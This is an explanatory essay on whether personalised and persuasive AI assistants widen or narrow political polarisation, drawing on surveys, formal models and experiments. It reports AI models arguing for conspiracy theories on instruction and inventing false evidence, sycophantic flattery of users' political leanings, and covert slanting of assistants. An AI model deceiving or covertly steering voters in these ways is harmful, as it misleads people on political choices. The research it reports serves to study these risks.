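# How personalised persuasive AI assistants affect political polarisation

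## Political polarisation and AI systems as political advisers

Political polarisation is the division of a public into opposed camps that want different things from government or dislike each other. Political scientists have long argued about its causes, focusing mostly on parties, partisan news channels and social media. Conversational AI is a newer possible cause. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have been able to ask a chatbot about a candidate, a ballot measure or a rumour and get a fluent answer in seconds, sometimes based partly on information it already has about them. Experiments have found that such conversations can change political opinions.

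That finding is about individuals and doesn't show what happens to the public as a whole. If AI changes many people's minds, political camps may move closer together, further apart, or in the same direction with the distance between them unchanged. Much depends on which people hear which messages, and from which AI system.

### What polarisation means

Ideological polarisation is how far apart groups or individuals stand on policy questions. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to place themselves on a scale, say from 0 (abolish the carbon tax) to 100 (double it), and comparing the answers. Affective polarisation is how much supporters of one party dislike or distrust supporters of another. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

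Ideological and affective polarisation can move in opposite directions. Suppose the supporters of two parties average 35 and 65 on the carbon tax before an election campaign and 40 and 60 after it, while each side's thermometer rating of the other drops from 40 to 25. Ideological polarisation has fallen, because the gap on the tax has narrowed from 30 points to 20, but affective polarisation has risen. A chatbot could produce this pattern by moving both sides towards a compromise on the tax while telling each that the other's politicians are crooks. A study that measured only policy opinions would miss the rise in affective polarisation.

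Convergence is a fall in the distance between the opinions of opposing groups. Entrenchment means that people's existing opinions become more extreme, more confident or harder to change. A voter whose opinion score stays at 65 but who goes from fairly sure to certain has become entrenched without widening the gap between groups. Convergence and entrenchment can also happen at once, as when one group moves from 65 to 50 while the other stays at 35 but becomes more certain. The gap between two groups' average opinions therefore does not measure how firmly anyone holds a view.

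### Answering, adapting and persuading

Discussions of "AI persuasion" often conflate three things. An assistant, meaning a general-purpose AI chatbot that a person consults, may answer a question. It may also adapt the answer to the person asking. Or someone may instruct an AI to move opinion in a chosen direction, which makes it a persuader. The term "persuader" also covers human canvassers and advertisers.

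NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) illustrates how answering can gradually become adapting. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. It replied that it should not try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, and offered to compare candidates on criteria he chose. On immigration, it listed the record of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito. Rachel Fetty Anderson had published less on the subject, and ChatGPT did not fill the gaps with standard Democratic positions. All of this is answering, because nobody has directed the replies toward a particular result, but they can still influence a voter, since any answer includes some facts and leaves out others.

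Johnson had also told ChatGPT, however, that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. The system could then personalise its answers, which means changing them according to information it has or infers about the user. Personalisation does not require users to state their politics. ChatGPT has a memory that stores information from a user's earlier conversations. According to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton, this information can shape later answers even if the user never asked ChatGPT to remember anything. The audit found small shifts towards the user's own party.

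A related problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. Johnson had noticed this and called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a postdoctoral researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might pick out material that reinforces a user's existing leaning, so that "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". This would entrench the user's views even if nobody were trying to influence them.

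An AI system acts as a persuader when someone other than the user sets its goal. A campaign could put the same underlying model that Johnson used on a website, with hidden instructions to win visitors over to one candidate. Researchers do much the same when they tell a model which side to argue. Their experiments measure what AI can do when directed to persuade, which is different from what happens when a voter like Johnson asks an assistant about a list of races. Likewise, an ordinary assistant's reluctance to endorse candidates does not show what a campaign could build.

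Persuasive, personalised and general-purpose AI assistants overlap. An assistant built to persuade can tailor its messages to each user. A company can also give a general-purpose assistant a political slant during post-training, which follows a model's initial learning from text and shapes how it behaves. Users would have trouble telling the slanted answers from plain ones.

### How many people ask AI about politics

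The Algorithms+Elections Project cites 2026 estimates of 8% and 40% for the share of US adults who have used AI for election information, and attributes the range to how the pollster asks. The 8% figure comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of 5,273 adults surveyed on 12–18 October said they were using chatbots for information related to that year's elections. The 40% figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center, two American nonprofits. In a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 21% of adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

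Sampling error is far too small to explain a fivefold difference, since Pew's margin was 1.5 percentage points. The questions also differ in several ways. Pew asked about chatbots, one year's elections, and what people were doing at the time, more than two weeks before the vote. A question about whether someone has used "AI" also covers other tools and past occasions. AP-NORC's wording also includes people who had not yet used AI but intended to.

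The share of people who report using chatbots for politics depends heavily on how broad a topic the question covers. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a survey of 1,000 adults from March 2026, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, leaving about 44% who do. Around 24% used them to fact-check something they had seen or heard, 23% to learn more about a current issue, and 8% to gather material for winning an argument. Someone who once asked ChatGPT how tariffs work belongs in that 44% but has no reason to say yes to Pew's question about the elections.

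Estimates of how many people get news from AI chatbots also depend on how often someone must do so to count as a user. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reported that in August 2025, 2% of adults got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely. The share of users is therefore 9% or 25%, depending on whether "rarely" counts. In February 2026, Pew asked a yes-or-no question, whether people ever use chatbots to get news, and 13% of adults said yes (Pew Research Center, 2026). *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reported that the audience had grown since 2025, although comparing the 25% with the 13% would suggest that it had halved in six months. Presumably many people who would choose "rarely" from a list of frequencies answer "no" to a yes-or-no question.

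Percentages also depend on the group they describe. Pew's 8% of adults is 15% of chatbot users, because only about half of adults use chatbots. NPR reported that 42% of chatbot users search for information with them, but in the Pew Research Center tables 42% is the share of all adults, and the share of chatbot users is 86%.

Polls that ask about intentions have found lower numbers than those that ask broadly about use. In a May 2026 Change Research poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15% said they were likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. The figure was 9% among voters undecided about which party to back for Congress, which is some evidence against the expectation that AI will mainly influence undecided voters. AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023) reported a figure close to the 15%,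 with 14% of adults at least somewhat likely to use AI for information about the 2024 presidential election. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) shows that overall chatbot use rose substantially between 2024 and 2026. Plans to consult AI about candidates do not seem to have kept pace, though the Change Research and AP-NORC polls covered different populations.

Survey questions about chatbot use may miss the most common kind of exposure, the AI-written summary at the top of search results. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reported that 77% of adults come across these summaries at least sometimes, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% say they read them. A voter who searches for a candidate's name and reads the summary can truthfully deny having used a chatbot. These figures do not measure how many of the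 summaries concern politics.

The 8% figure is the better estimate of how many adults deliberately use chatbots to prepare for the 2026 midterms. The 40% figure is probably nearer to the share who have ever used AI in connection with politics. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com, reports that of the people in Pew's 8%, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is only about 3% of all adults. Most people seem uneasy about such help, as 63% of Verasight's respondents were uncomfortable with letting a chatbot help them pick a candidate.

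### Two groups and two persuaders

Simple arithmetic helps connect influence on individuals with division in the public. Suppose two equal-sized groups of voters average 30 and 70 in their support for a policy on a 100-point scale, a gap of 40 points. One persuader opposes the policy and another supports it, and each moves any listener 4 points towards its position.

If everyone hears both persuaders, every voter moves 4 points down and 4 points up, ending where they started. If each group hears only its own side, the averages move out to 26 and 74 and the gap grows to 48. If each group hears only the other side, the averages move in to 34 and 66 and the gap falls to 32. The gap differs only because the audiences do, since the persuaders are equally effective in all three cases.

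If the supporting persuader improves so that it moves people 6 points while its opponent still moves them 4, and everyone hears both, both averages rise by 2 points, to 32 and 72. The gap is still 40, so a measure of polarisation shows no change, although those 2 points could decide a close referendum.

| Who hears whom | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hears anything | 30 | 70 | 40 |
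| Everyone hears both persuaders (4 points each) | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Each group hears only its own side | 26 | 74 | 48 |
| Each group hears only the other side | 34 | 66 | 32 |
| Everyone hears both, supporter moves people 6 points | 32 | 72 | 40 |

There is a general rule behind the table. Let S be the number of points by which the supporting persuader moves a listener, and O the number for the opposing one. Then:

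change in gap = S × (share of the 70 group that hears the supporter − share of the 30 group that does) + O × (share of the 30 group that hears the opponent − share of the 70 group that does)

When each persuader reaches the same share of both groups, both brackets are zero, and the gap does not change however strong either persuader becomes, because strength only multiplies a difference in exposure. Partial separation has a smaller effect than full separation. If three quarters of each group hear only their own side and the remaining quarter hear only the other, the gap grows from 40 to 44. The effect also shrinks when fewer people listen. If each group hears only its own side but just 8% of each group is listening (Pew's figure), the gap grows from 40 to 40.64.

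Group averages can also stay the same while people within each group move apart. Suppose half of each group hears only the supporter and the other half hears only the opponent. The averages stay at 30 and 70, but people who all began at 30 are now at either 26 or 34.

The example assumes that effects are equal (a message moves every listener the same distance) and additive (hearing both messages has the effect of the two summed). Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. A voter at 30 may dismiss the case for the policy and accept the case against it, and a second message may have less effect than the first. Unequal effects can change the outcome even when everybody hears the same thing. An assistant that moved each person a tenth of the way towards 50, for example, would leave the groups at 32 and 68, a gap of 36. The arithmetic also leaves out confidence and dislike of the other party,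 so it covers only ideological polarisation.

Four positions on how AI will affect political division rest on different assumptions about these inputs. The first is that opposing persuaders will cancel out and leave the gap near 40, because both sides will have capable AI and voters will hear from both. The second is that widely shared systems will bring opinions closer and reduce the gap below 40, because people across the spectrum will consult the same few assistants and get broadly similar answers. The third is that personal assistants will entrench existing opinions, because a system that knows its user will tend to supply arguments for that user's own side. This would widen the gap towards 48 and make people surer of their views. The fourth is that the outcome depends on whoever controls the strongest systems and decides whom they reach. Those controllers can widen the gap, narrow it,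 or leave it at 40 and move everyone 2 points in the direction that suits them.

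## The case that opposing AI persuaders cancel out

The idea that rival persuaders neutralise each other is much older than AI. Election campaigns spend heavily on persuasion, yet researchers who compared voters' opinions before and after a campaign often found little change. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller explained how this could happen even if voters can be persuaded. People hear messages from politicians and journalists, accept some of them, and answer pollsters based on whatever comes to mind. If liberal and conservative messages are about equally intense, each side can win over many people while overall opinion barely changes.

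In Zaller's account, though, opposing messages can still affect polarisation. People who follow politics closely hear messages from both sides, recognise which side each comes from, and tend to reject the other side's. One of Zaller's examples is the Vietnam War. While leaders of both parties backed the war, well-informed Americans, both liberal and conservative, supported it more than less-informed Americans did. After the leaders split, well-informed liberals turned against the war and well-informed conservatives mostly did not.

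The two groups of voters from the earlier example, whose support for a policy averages 30 and 70, illustrate this. Suppose everyone hears both persuaders, and each persuader moves listeners who already lean its way by 4 points but other listeners by only 1. The 70 group moves up 4 and down 1, to 73, and the 30 group moves to 27. The average across all voters is still 50, so the persuaders have cancelled out in the national polls, but the gap between the groups has grown from 40 to 46.

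Dennis Chong and James Druckman ran experiments on competing messages in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). Participants read about a plan to limit urban growth or a hate group's request to hold a rally. Each argument used a frame, a way of presenting the issue that emphasises one consideration, such as free speech or public safety for the rally. A single strong frame moved opinion, while two strong frames on opposite sides left average opinion close to that of people who had read neither. A strong frame prevailed over a weak one, and repeating the weak one made little difference. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when time passed between two opposing messages, the effect of the earlier one had often faded and the later one had more influence.

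### The three premises

The argument that opposing AI persuaders cancel out assumes that both sides can obtain them, that they are about equally strong, and that the same voters hear both.

The premise about access is the easiest to accept. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The models also usually argue the side they are given. In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that researchers had instructed to argue for or against it. OpenAI's standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.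 Among four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of such conversations, Grok 4 in 94% and Gemini 3 Pro in 88%. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% and usually argued the opposite. A campaign whose case rests on falsehoods might find GPT-5.2 useless, but it could have used any of the other three.

The same experiments give some support to the premise of equal strength, at least when one model argues both sides. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the conspiracy theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that chance could easily explain. The standard version produced similar results, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. The effects became unequal when Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Arguing against the theory still lowered belief by about 11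 points, but arguing for it raised belief by less than 5. Two sides with identical technology can therefore differ in persuasive strength if one of them needs to lie. This imbalance would shift both groups towards the stronger side, as in the earlier table.

Even if the average effects are equal, individuals may not end up where they began. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of the people who heard the case against their conspiracy theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Small shifts were more common among those who heard the case for it.

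It is much less certain that the same voters will hear both sides. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that persuasive conversations rarely arise when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Suppose two opposing persuaders each reach 8% of voters, and hearing one does not affect the chance of hearing the other. Only 0.64% of voters would hear both, or about 4% of those who heard either. Even if the group averages did not change, nearly everyone who heard a persuader would have moved one way or the other, with no opposing persuader to move them back. In practice the overlap could be larger, since people interested in politics seek out more political content, or smaller, if people choose assistants whose views they like.

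### Informed voters and unmoved voters

Bayesian persuasion, a model from economics, describes someone who weighs evidence better than a model of two opposite pushes does. In it, a sender chooses what evidence a rational listener will see in order to influence the listener's decision. The sender can't falsify the evidence but can decide how revealing it will be, and the listener knows what the sender decided. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) analyses the case of a single AI sender, and its formulas cover the following small example.

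A voter thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a policy works and will support it if that chance reaches 0.5. Without more evidence, the voter opposes it. A campaign that favours the policy now commissions a pilot study. If the policy works, the study always reports success. If the policy doesn't work, the study is lenient enough to report success three times in seven anyway. The chance of a favourable report is

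0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

and the chance that the policy works, given a favourable report, is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. That is just enough to win the voter's support. A more lenient study would produce more favourable reports, but the voter would no longer believe them enough to act on them.

The campaign thus wins the voter's support with probability 0.6 for a policy that works with probability 0.3, without lying or misleading anyone about the study's design. Half the favourable reports are wrong, so the voter makes the right decision 70% of the time, the same as if they had opposed the policy without reading anything.

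If a campaign that opposes the policy can get the same evidence, it gains by commissioning a decisive test whenever the voter is unsure but leans towards support, since the test might show that the policy fails. When the voter is unsure but leans towards opposition, the favourable campaign gains by doing the same. Either way, one campaign will commission the test, so the voter learns whether the policy works and supports it with probability 0.3.

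| Who supplies evidence | Chance the voter supports the policy | Chance the voter decides correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.7 |
| Only the opposing campaign | 0 | 0.7 |
| Only the favourable campaign | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Both campaigns | 0.3 | 1 |

Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica worked out much of the general theory of competing senders. According to Yachbes and Tardos's summary, they identified conditions under which competing senders reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Full disclosure needs further conditions. Dilip Ravindran and Zhihan Cui proved it for senders with directly opposed interests under one such condition. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that this condition can hold only if the listener has a different best choice in every possible situation. The example above meets that requirement. A policy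 that might fail, work slightly or work very well would not, because a voter can only support or oppose it. Neither campaign would have a reason to reveal whether a successful policy worked slightly or very well, though the voter would still learn which way to vote.

In this model, competition informs the voter, who switches to supporting the policy in exactly the cases where it works. If the two campaigns had cancelled out, support would have returned to zero, its level before anyone supplied evidence. A second voter who started out 70% sure that the policy works would have disagreed with the first, but after full disclosure the two would believe the same thing. The Bayesian version of the argument therefore predicts that voters' beliefs will converge on factual disputes, while the version with equal pushes predicts no change. A voter who would oppose the policy even if it worked stays opposed.

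The Bayesian version also depends less on the two campaigns being equally strong. The opposing campaign doesn't need to be as eloquent as its rival, provided it can get the decisive evidence and show it to the voter.

### Competition between AI companies

Collina and colleagues extend Bayesian persuasion from single messages to conversations between a user and several AI systems, each built by a company with its own aims. They describe everyone's aims with a utility function, which gives each outcome a score for how good it is for that person or company. Their central condition is that some mixture of the companies' utility functions comes close to the user's own. In geometric language, the user's utility lies approximately in the convex hull of the companies' utilities, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. If u is the user's utility and U₁ to Uₖ are the companies', there must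 be weights w₁ to wₖ that are non-negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state of the world

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted error.

Suppose one company wants the user to vote wisely by the user's own standards but also gets a bonus if the vote goes to party A. A second company also wants the user to vote wisely but gets an equal bonus if the vote goes to party B. Neither is trustworthy alone. But if we average the two companies' utilities, the bonus term is the same whichever party the user votes for, so the average is the user's own utility plus a constant.

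When the condition holds, the user does almost as well as with a single AI that fully shares the user's aims, falling short by at most 2ε. This is true in every Nash equilibrium, where no company can do better by changing its system while the others keep theirs. The proof is based on what would happen if one company switched to the system that would be best for the user. In equilibrium, no company would gain from that switch. Since the user's interests are nearly a mixture of the companies' interests, the user wouldn't gain much either, so the user must already have been close to the best outcome.

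The main theorem also requires that the switch have the same result whichever company makes it. This requirement is met if the ideal system could tell the user which choice is best. The guarantee holds without this requirement in another version, where the user tries out all the systems and then relies on one.

Collina and colleagues tested the central condition using Pew survey answers from real people and nine language models. On each of the four sets of questions they present, the best weighted mixture of models matched a person's answers better than any single model did, across 50 randomly chosen respondents. Adding models generally improved the match. But the weights can matter a great deal. In a separate test with film ratings, a plain average of 100 simulated AI raters did worse than the best single rater. Someone who consults many slanted assistants and averages their answers therefore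 can't be sure that the slants will cancel out.

The model so far covers one user, or many who want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users with different aims. The paper compares companies that can offer each user a different system with companies that must offer everyone the same one. With personalisation, a similar mixture condition ensures that every user does nearly as well as they would with an AI built for them, within the limits of the information the companies share. Without personalisation, every user can be badly served even when that condition holds.

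Their counterexample has two companies and two users. In a political version, each company is allied with a party, and each party has one supporter among the users. A company wants its own party's supporter to be well informed, but it cares twice as much about keeping the other party's supporter at home. Each user votes only if they learn which candidate suits them. If a company must give both users the same answers, informing its own supporter also informs the other one, so it loses more than it gains. Both companies therefore withhold the information, and both users stay uninformed. If the companies can answer each user differently, each informs its own supporter, so both users learn which candidate suits them.

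When someone with unusual aims joins a personalised market, the existing users keep their guarantee, but in a market with one policy for all, the newcomer can remove that guarantee. A single policy can still serve everyone if each company's interests are a mixture of its users' interests, but Collina and colleagues found this stricter condition harder to satisfy in polling data.

### Whether users and companies behave as the theory requires

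The voter in the pilot-study example isn't misled, because they know how lenient the study is and discount its reports accordingly. Evidence is mixed on whether people discount an AI's arguments in this way. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and belief still fell by 9 points. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) covers 60 British policy issues on which AI had proved especially persuasive in earlier research. Disclosing the AI's persuasive intent reduced its influence on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a label had a small effect.

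The two results may be compatible. The AI in *Just the Facts* had good evidence for its position, and its effect largely depended on being able to use facts and counterarguments. A rational listener has no reason to discount sound evidence because the speaker has a motive for presenting it. Recognising bad evidence is harder, and people did poorly at it in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues. About 27% of the AI's supporting claims were false when it argued for a conspiracy theory, compared with 12% when it argued against one. Participants nevertheless rated the AI as about equally unbiased in both cases.

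Collina and colleagues allow for some irrationality. In one version of their model, the user sometimes picks a worse option, though better options remain more likely, and the guarantee still holds with a larger margin of error. The user must still draw correct conclusions from the systems' output, which is hard for someone hearing about a tariff for the first time.

Users must also choose well between companies, at least in versions of the argument where each user relies on one provider. This is harder for political advice than for restaurants, because a voter misled about a tariff may never find out. Users' impressions may not help much. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, people rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories higher for argument quality and new information than the AI that argued against them. It probably helped that participants had chosen theories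 they half believed, so this AI was agreeing with them. In an analysis pooling all four experiments, however, the AI that argued against the theories received somewhat better overall ratings. Neither result is evidence that satisfaction is a dependable guide to accuracy.

Finally, the theory assumes that a company is committed to the system it releases, so users can learn how it behaves before relying on it. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that training a model is slow and expensive. But a company can rewrite a model's hidden instructions in minutes or replace the model itself. Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro while Costello and colleagues were still collecting data on it. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that models of "cheap talk", in which nobody is bound to a communication strategy in advance, may become more relevant as AI systems come to remember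 users and adapt to them.

Cheap talk also allows lying, which Bayesian persuasion assumes doesn't happen. When Costello and colleagues let the newer models invent evidence for a conspiracy theory, 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's supporting claims were false, as were 82% of Grok 4's and 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's. An opposing AI would first have to convince the voter that the evidence was made up, and the voter would have to decide which AI to believe.

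### Whether well-served users agree with each other

Even if every assumption held, the guarantee would only cover how well each user achieves their own aims. Users who want the same thing and disagree only about facts should come to agree as they learn more, but those who want different things may discover that they disagree more than they realised.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* includes a polling test in which each user represents a group, such as conservatives or liberals. The more members of the group choose an answer, the better it scores for that user. Suppose 80% of conservatives and 20% of liberals favour some answer. Users who maximised their score would always give their own group's majority answer, so every conservative would choose it and no liberal would. The gap would widen from 60 percentage points to 100, yet every user would be perfectly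 served by this measure. Collina and colleagues use the measure to see how well combinations of AI models can match a group's views, and they don't recommend it as a goal for voters. But their guarantee doesn't limit how far apart the groups may end up. It also doesn't cover affective polarisation, because the users' utility functions don't include what they think of one another.

### What happens when people hear both sides

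Costello and colleagues come close to showing that one AI can undo another's persuasion. After an AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants had a second conversation in which another AI corrected the first one's false claims. In the experiment with the unrestricted GPT-4o, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With the standard GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below. One participant, who was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, went from 49% confidence to 99% after the first conversation and 10% after the second.

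The correcting AI had large advantages over the persuading one. Before the second conversation, participants read that the first AI might have used false information, and they had to confirm that they understood they had probably seen false claims. The correcting AI had the whole transcript, including the persuader's hidden instructions, and was told to rebut each false claim. It also spoke last, almost immediately after the first conversation. A rival campaign would usually have neither the transcript nor an audience that had been warned about false claims. Speaking last can't fully explain the result, because in the fourth experiment a correction also followed the conversations *against* conspiracy theories, and there the earlier fall in belief persisted. The correction seems to have worked largely because it was accurate and people knew that they had been misled. That is closer to disclosure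 in the Bayesian model than to a second persuader arguing the opposite side.

The fourth experiment also suggests that opposing persuaders can change private belief by similar amounts but have different effects on what people share. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, the proportion of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for one, that proportion rose by only about 9 points, and the increase could have been due to chance. Both models still raised private belief by more than 20 points.

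There seem to be few experiments in which one person faces two opposed AIs at the same time. The closest come from research on supervising AI through debate, where two systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had people judge questions about a story they hadn't read. They were right 78% of the time after a debate between AIs and 80% after consulting a single AI, so adding a second AI didn't help. When humans took the AIs' place, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consulting a single adviser. The AI debaters of the time were bad at finding useful quotations and often repeated themselves.

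Later studies have found that debate between AIs can help people judge claims more accurately. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged whether claims about the disease were true after questioning, over three rounds, either one AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time, or two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser left it slightly lower, at 60%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern on little-known topics in science and technology. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

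In the study by Rahman and colleagues, participants with mainstream views changed their answer in 24% of debate sessions, going from wrong to right in about 15% of sessions and from right to wrong in about 9%. With a single adviser, they changed their answer in 38% of sessions and became less accurate overall. Hearing both sides therefore led to fewer changes, and a larger share of them were corrections. This is more consistent with opposing persuaders informing voters than with their leaving voters' views unchanged.

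Debate also helped both groups about equally. Accuracy rose from 64% to 71% among mainstream participants and from 62% to 69% among sceptics. The groups' opinions may not have drawn closer, though, since two groups can be equally accurate while making mistakes about different claims.

None of these debate experiments measured political attitudes. Their questions had correct answers, the two AIs were copies of the same model, and the researchers arranged for participants to hear both sides together. Whether to double a carbon tax has no such answer, and a voter considering it may hear the two persuaders a month apart, or hear only one. A direct test would randomly assign supporters of both parties to hear one AI persuader, the other, or both in varying order, and would measure their views on the policy and their feelings about the other party again some weeks later.

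## The case that widely shared AI systems bring opinions closer

A few general-purpose assistants serve a very large share of AI users. OpenAI reports more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, and Google reports more than a billion monthly Gemini users, according to Alex Kotran's *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (2026). The argument that these systems bring opinions closer depends on them giving Democrats and Republicans much the same answers.

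In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews calls chatbots a "converging" technology, meaning that they give people a more similar picture of the world. He gives American network television as an earlier example. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three evening newscasts, which resembled each other because none had much to gain from being different. He calls social media "diverging" because its algorithms choose different material for each user. Matthews expects chatbots to work more like the newscasts, because companies train them on largely the same text and the chatbots treat everyone in much the same way until a user supplies some context.

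Noah Smith, an economics blogger, makes a similar case in an essay republished in Asia Times. A Democrat who discusses politics with friends mostly talks to other Democrats, whereas a chatbot has learned from text by people of both parties. Its answers should therefore be closer to the national average than the friends' opinions are. The philosopher Dan Williams thinks chatbot answers lean heavily towards expert opinion, according to *Anti-social media*, an account of his work published by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. The average citizen and the average expert disagree on many issues, so Smith and Williams are predicting convergence on different positions.

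Fact-checking requests on the social network X provide some evidence that different companies' AI systems agree. Renault and colleagues (2026), whose results Smith quotes, collected about 1.67 million requests in which users asked Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, or its rival Perplexity to check a post. When both systems rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. Human fact-checkers who rated a sample of 100 posts agreed with each other 64% of the time, so the systems probably disagreed partly because the posts were hard to judge. Still, agreement in about half of cases is a weak basis for a shared picture of reality. The systems may agree more on routine questions that users don't ask them to check.

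Renault and colleagues also showed AI fact-checks to some of the 1,592 Americans in a survey experiment. The fact-checks made their beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies.

### Why companies might sell accuracy

Eric Levitz argues in Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) that AI companies have a commercial reason to make their models accurate. Social media companies earn money from attention, so a flat-Earth video makes them more money than an astrophysics lecture if it attracts more viewers. AI companies mainly want to sell models that do useful work, and a law firm won't pay for one that gets case law wrong.

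A company could sell an accurate model to law firms and a flattering one to everyone else. Levitz thinks this is hard, because a model that reasons badly about politics is likely to reason badly at work too. He cites the misguided update that led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025.

That episode is better evidence against crude political bias than against a mild slant. A law firm has little reason to care how a model describes a Senate candidate if it gets the contracts right. Smith believes AI developers struggle to pass on their politics to their models, but *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), on the blog From Arse to Elbow, objects that Grok leans further right than its competitors, as one would expect given its owner.

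Levitz also recognises that the incentive could change if a company that was losing business customers turned to consumers and competed for their attention, as social media companies do. An opinion article in the Miami Herald argues that the incentives already reward flattery and that chatbots could be a more potent version of social media. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how much of a company's income comes from businesses rather than from advertising or personal subscriptions.

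Levitz also argues that chatbots could help experts' conclusions reach people who dislike experts. Admitting an error to another person can feel like admitting that they are cleverer, particularly if others are watching. A chatbot conversation is usually private, and the chatbot can answer a tenth follow-up question as politely as the first.

Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative", according to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage*, and says his strongest reason for believing it is his own extensive use of chatbots. He expects an effect only "at the margin", and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do far more to reduce right-wing populism.

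### The Financial Times simulation

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, tried to measure the effect in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published on 28 March 2026. In a passage that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) reproduces, he suggests that chatbots belong with radio and television, which favoured the voices of elites and experts. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* describes most of his method, and James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), describes the final calculation:

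1. Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans' policy preferences and political beliefs.
2. He created simulated users, each of them a language model playing the part of a person. Half had no stated political background, and half had a persona based on the beliefs of real Americans.
3. He assigned these users to chatbots with data from the polling company YouGov on which AI platforms supporters of each party prefer.
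4. Each chatbot discussed each topic several times with simulated users.
5. He estimated each user's opinion after the conversation as a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the user's starting position and 20% on the chatbot's response.

Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. For most users this meant a push to the right from Grok and a slight push to the left from the other three. But Grok's answers were more moderate than the views of committed conservatives, and the other models' answers were more moderate than the views of people on the far left. Burn-Murdoch reported that hardliners on both sides moved away from extreme beliefs on average, even when the chatbot had information about their politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy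 theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the population as a whole.

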